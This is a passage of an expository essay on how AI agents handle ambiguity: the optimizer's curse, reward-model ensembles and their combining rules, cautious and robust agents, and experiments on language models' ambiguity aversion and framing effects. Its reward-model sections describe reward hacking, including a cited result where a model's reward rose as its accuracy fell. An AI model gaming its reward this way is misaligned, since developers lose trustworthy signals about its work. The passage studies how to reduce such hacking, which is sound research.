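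One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that any cautious agent needs a setting like this, as Cohen and Hutter's agent needs β, and that an explicit setting is better than a hidden one. Designers can test several values on held-out data and see how wide the credal sets become with each. It also helps to label each example with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single outcome, because the reports "certainly 50%" and "either 30% or 70%" then no longer fit the data equally well. Javanmardi and colleagues use such labels for this reason and leave open whether a network could learn valid credal sets from ordinary labels alone.

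## What happens when trained systems act on this uncertainty?

A network's errors do more damage once an agent uses the network's estimates to choose between options, because the option with the highest estimate is often one that the network overrates. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 server configurations are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the network overrates the configuration with the highest estimate by about 2.5. The overestimate grows with the number of options, from about 1.5 with 10 configurations to about 3.9 with 10,000.

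A Bayesian can correct for the curse without being averse to ambiguity. Suppose the configurations' true values also vary, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an estimate's error has variance v. Given the estimate, the expected true value is

estimate / (1 + v)

Suppose an agent's prior for each configuration's value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors in its estimates are also normal. A configuration with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, while one with an estimate of 2.5 and an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.25, so the agent chooses the first. When an ensemble's members disagree more where their errors are larger, the agent in effect penalizes disagreement. If the agent has the prior and the variances right, the options it chooses are worth, on average, what it expected.

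This correction moves every estimate towards the average, so it raises those below it. An uncertain option with an estimate of −2.5 rises to −1.25, whereas a worst-case rule would lower it further. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged if all the errors have the same variance. The Bayesian and the ambiguity-averse agent therefore behave alike mainly towards options that look unusually good, which are the ones an optimizer picks.

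### Several reward models instead of one

When developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, the optimizer's curse appears as reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) proposed training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.25, to four invented responses that three reward models have scored.

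| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.25 × variance | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fools two models | 10, 10, 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Excellent | 8, 8, 17 | 11 | 8 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Fools all three | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the mean ranks the response that two models overrate above the sound one. Coste and colleagues point out that one model's overestimate can be enough to make the mean misleading, while the minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate.

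The variance penalty is also flawed because it ranks the sound response above the excellent one, even though all three reward models score the excellent one higher. Maximality would therefore exclude the sound response. The penalty doesn't distinguish disagreement about whether a response is good from disagreement about how good it is.

The soft minimum avoids this flaw. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by letting an adversary shift probability towards the members with the lowest scores, at a price of c per unit of KL divergence. A response with scores r is then worth

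−c × ln(average of e^(−r/c))

The table uses c = 2. The formula approaches the mean as c grows and the minimum as c approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, which is the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, and with five its typical error is about 71%.

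A Bayesian interpretation of KL-regularized training gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. Uncertainty then raises a response's value, and the response that two models score too highly gets 9.2 instead of its mean of 8. This derivation assumes the distribution of rewards is correct, so it doesn't account for the optimizer's curse. A Bayesian case for the penalty has to come from the earlier argument about noisy estimates.

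### When the reward models share an error

None of the rules in the table helps with the last response, which all three models score too highly. Hahami and colleagues report that the cautious rules of Coste and colleagues reduced reward hacking in early experiments. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all members share some errors. Ensembles whose members already differed before they were trained as reward models did better than ensembles whose members differed only because of that training. Taking the minimum score could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was too small or its members too similar.

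Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. Suppose J judges (models that score responses) make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If ρ is zero, four judges cut the variance to a quarter. In a test with real judges, four reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.56 for that result, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.8 independent ones. For the 100 configurations, averaging four independent networks would lower the overestimate from 2.5 to 1.25, but averaging four networks as correlated as those judges would lower it only to about 2.0.

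Agreement between the judges can hide a shared error, as it can in any ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can reveal such an error without further assumptions. To detect one, developers need outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and the judges picked one answer per problem. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer to 44 of the 120.

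| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The differences between the rules are too small to mean anything. Using all five judges was slightly better than the average result from using just one, and it clearly reduced how much the judges overrated the answers they picked. In this test, almost all the benefit came from averaging, and pessimism had no measurable benefit. The small model was right in only about 3% of its attempts, so a stronger model might give a different result.

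Training optimizes against the judges harder than choosing among 32 answers does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, a language model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators at first became more accurate on the same kind of mathematics problems. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly averaging reduces reward hacking as developers add reward models from different training runs. But adding runs can remove only errors that differ between them, and the experiments suggest that many errors are the same across runs.

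These results refine the 2023 conclusion without overturning it. They come from small models, and Afrin and Shihab say nobody has established whether their findings hold for frontier-size generators.

### Agents that learn to be cautious

An agent that acts in the world can similarly use an ensemble to judge its own options. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021), an ensemble of neural networks represents the agent's uncertainty about its reward function. The agent plans with a "k-of-N" method, which draws N possible reward functions from the ensemble and looks for a policy that does well on the k functions where that policy does worst.

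Suppose nine of ten sampled reward functions value an unfamiliar action at 5, the tenth values it at −20, and asking for help is worth 0. If k is 10, the agent averages all ten values, gets 2.5, and takes the action. If k is 2, it averages the two lowest values, gets −7.5, and asks for help. An agent with a small k acts much like one that follows the worst-case rule, while an agent with k = N simply maximizes expected reward.

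The agent faced a series of tasks in which the cautious behaviour became less and less obvious. In the 2025 version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that it acted cautiously in all of them without task-specific safety information. This is encouraging, but the method still requires at least one network to detect the danger.

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe how an agent can learn caution from experience. Their method starts from ordinary meta-training, in which an agent with a memory practises on many tasks and learns to maximise its average reward across them. The best policy in this setting is that of a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of tasks, so the trained agent is neutral towards ambiguity.

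Grau-Moya and colleagues give an agent access to an ensemble during training. The ensemble's members agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, and the agent learns what to do when they disagree. An agent trained to be ambiguity-averse would avoid options with unknown payoffs, but would go back to comparing expected payoffs once it learned them.

In basic decision experiments, the trained agents became sensitive to ambiguity, but this sensitivity doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious. An agent that did well in training by taking chances whenever its advisers disagreed could learn to seek ambiguity. The designers therefore set the agent's attitude to ambiguity through their choice of training situations, and that attitude may not suit situations with very different stakes.

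### What robustness costs in ordinary conditions

Robust reinforcement learning trains an agent for environments that may respond to its actions differently from the training environment. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) let an adversary change the probabilities of what happens next, within a limit on KL divergence from the training environment.

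Suppose a manoeuvre is worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it fails 10% of the time in training, so its expected value is 9. A budget of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the chance of failure to about 26% and lower the expected value to 7.4. If a safer manoeuvre always earns 8, the robust agent chooses it and gives up 1 unit of expected value whenever the training environment was accurate. An agent that planned for certain failure would value the risky manoeuvre at 0 and might give up almost 9 units to avoid it.

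Kim and Sreenath argue that this hard minimum is too pessimistic because it goes far beyond any modest KL budget. They report that their method preserves performance in conditions like those in training and improves it when the environment's dynamics change. If so, an agent can be robust to moderate changes with little loss of performance. This robustness does not amount to caution about an unprecedented catastrophe, which a small KL budget around the training environment may exclude altogether.

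Caution does more harm when it keeps an agent from exploring. *Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) simulates a robot that can plan only a short distance ahead and starts near a small reward, with a larger one beyond its planning horizon. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids the unknown part of the map and stays near the small reward, while one that plans optimistically explores and reaches the larger reward.

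Beard and colleagues score plans with α-maximin, which balances a plan's lowest and highest values. The best balance depended on how much the robot could learn from each observation. Pessimistic planning worked well in fairly predictable environments, while optimistic planning did better in complex ones, where a single observation gave less information. This is a problem for the safety argument, because caution hurt performance most where the robot had the least information. But exploration is a good response to ignorance only if the agent can survive its mistakes, and surviving them was the difficulty in the trap bandit.

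### Do language models avoid the unknown urn?

Nobody trained today's language models to follow the worst-case rule, but they may have picked up some ambiguity aversion from human text and feedback. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gave several small open models a choice between two urns, based on Ellsberg's work. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model won a prize, such as $30, if someone drew a red ball from the urn it chose.

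Most of the models chose the urn with known odds nearly every time. People do so less consistently. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 Ellsberg experiments in which the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%. When it reasoned before answering, Tak and colleagues' main model otherwise came close to maximizing expected value, so it looked averse to ambiguity but not to risk.

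Other explanations fit these choices. A model that thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn expects $15 from either bet, so it may have chosen the known urn to break a tie. Offering a larger prize for the unknown urn would test this. A model that was breaking a tie would switch, but a strict worst-case agent would refuse the unknown urn even for $1,000, because it might hold no red balls. Every bet was on red, so a model that expected fewer red balls in the unknown urn would also have chosen the known one. Offering bets on black as well would rule out this explanation.

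The behaviour was also easy to disturb. One version of the model Olmo mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral towards ambiguity. Tak and colleagues also tried to make the models act sad, since sadness reduces ambiguity aversion in people. Their main model became slightly more averse to ambiguity when they described the emotion in the prompt, but less averse when they altered its internal activations instead. A larger model from the same family behaved erratically.

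Larger commercial models may not be more rational in this respect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave several generations of models classic questions about preferences and beliefs. The larger and more advanced models answered the belief questions more rationally, but their answers to the preference questions were more human-like. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility reduced the human-like answers only modestly. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and the six questions cover preferences in general, so the results provide little evidence about ambiguity aversion in current systems.

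### Does the attitude survive rewording?

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested how much wording affects choices. In each scenario, a model could keep 200 of 600 units for certain or gamble on keeping all 600. Half the scenarios gave the gamble's chance of success as exactly one in three, and half gave only a range of 10% to 50%. Each scenario was worded two ways, once in terms of what would be saved and once in terms of what would be lost.

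All six models chose the safe option less often when the text described losses. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 5% of the time with the loss wording and 84% with the other. These figures combine gambles that gave exact chances with gambles that gave ranges, so they don't measure ambiguity aversion. But Llama's gap must have been at least 58 points for ranges, because its gap for exact chances could not exceed 100, so its caution about ambiguous gambles depended heavily on wording.

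More information helped some models. When GPT-4.1 could read four short notes about the options, its gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the notes gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which may have favoured the safe option under either wording. All six models answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), which found that conversational models were sensitive to this kind of wording but reasoning models weren't. Newer systems may therefore be more stable. The six models were full-scale commercial and open models, unlike the small ones in the urn experiment, but none is among the strongest available now.

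### From bets to actions

A model's answers about urns would matter more for safety if they predicted what it does as an agent. The closest evidence is about risk rather than ambiguity. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models on dissimilar tasks, including steering a drone and deciding which patients to treat first. Most models kept their relative position, so one that took more risks than others in one task tended to do so in the rest. The experiment separated a model's beliefs about a situation from its decisions, so that differences in belief wouldn't be mistaken for differences in risk attitude.

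None of these experiments tests whether a model that avoids the unknown urn is also more careful when it acts. A test could give the model control of a company's updates, state the chance of a fault as 20% in some runs and as "between 5% and 35%" in others, and record how often it installs them. Repeating the runs with different wording, and with the unclear risk moved from installing to waiting, would show whether the model avoids ambiguity or just prefers to do nothing. Moving the risk to waiting matters most for safety because, in the power grid example, it was unclear what would happen if the agent did nothing. A model that reliably preferred the known urn might therefore also cut off the region's power.
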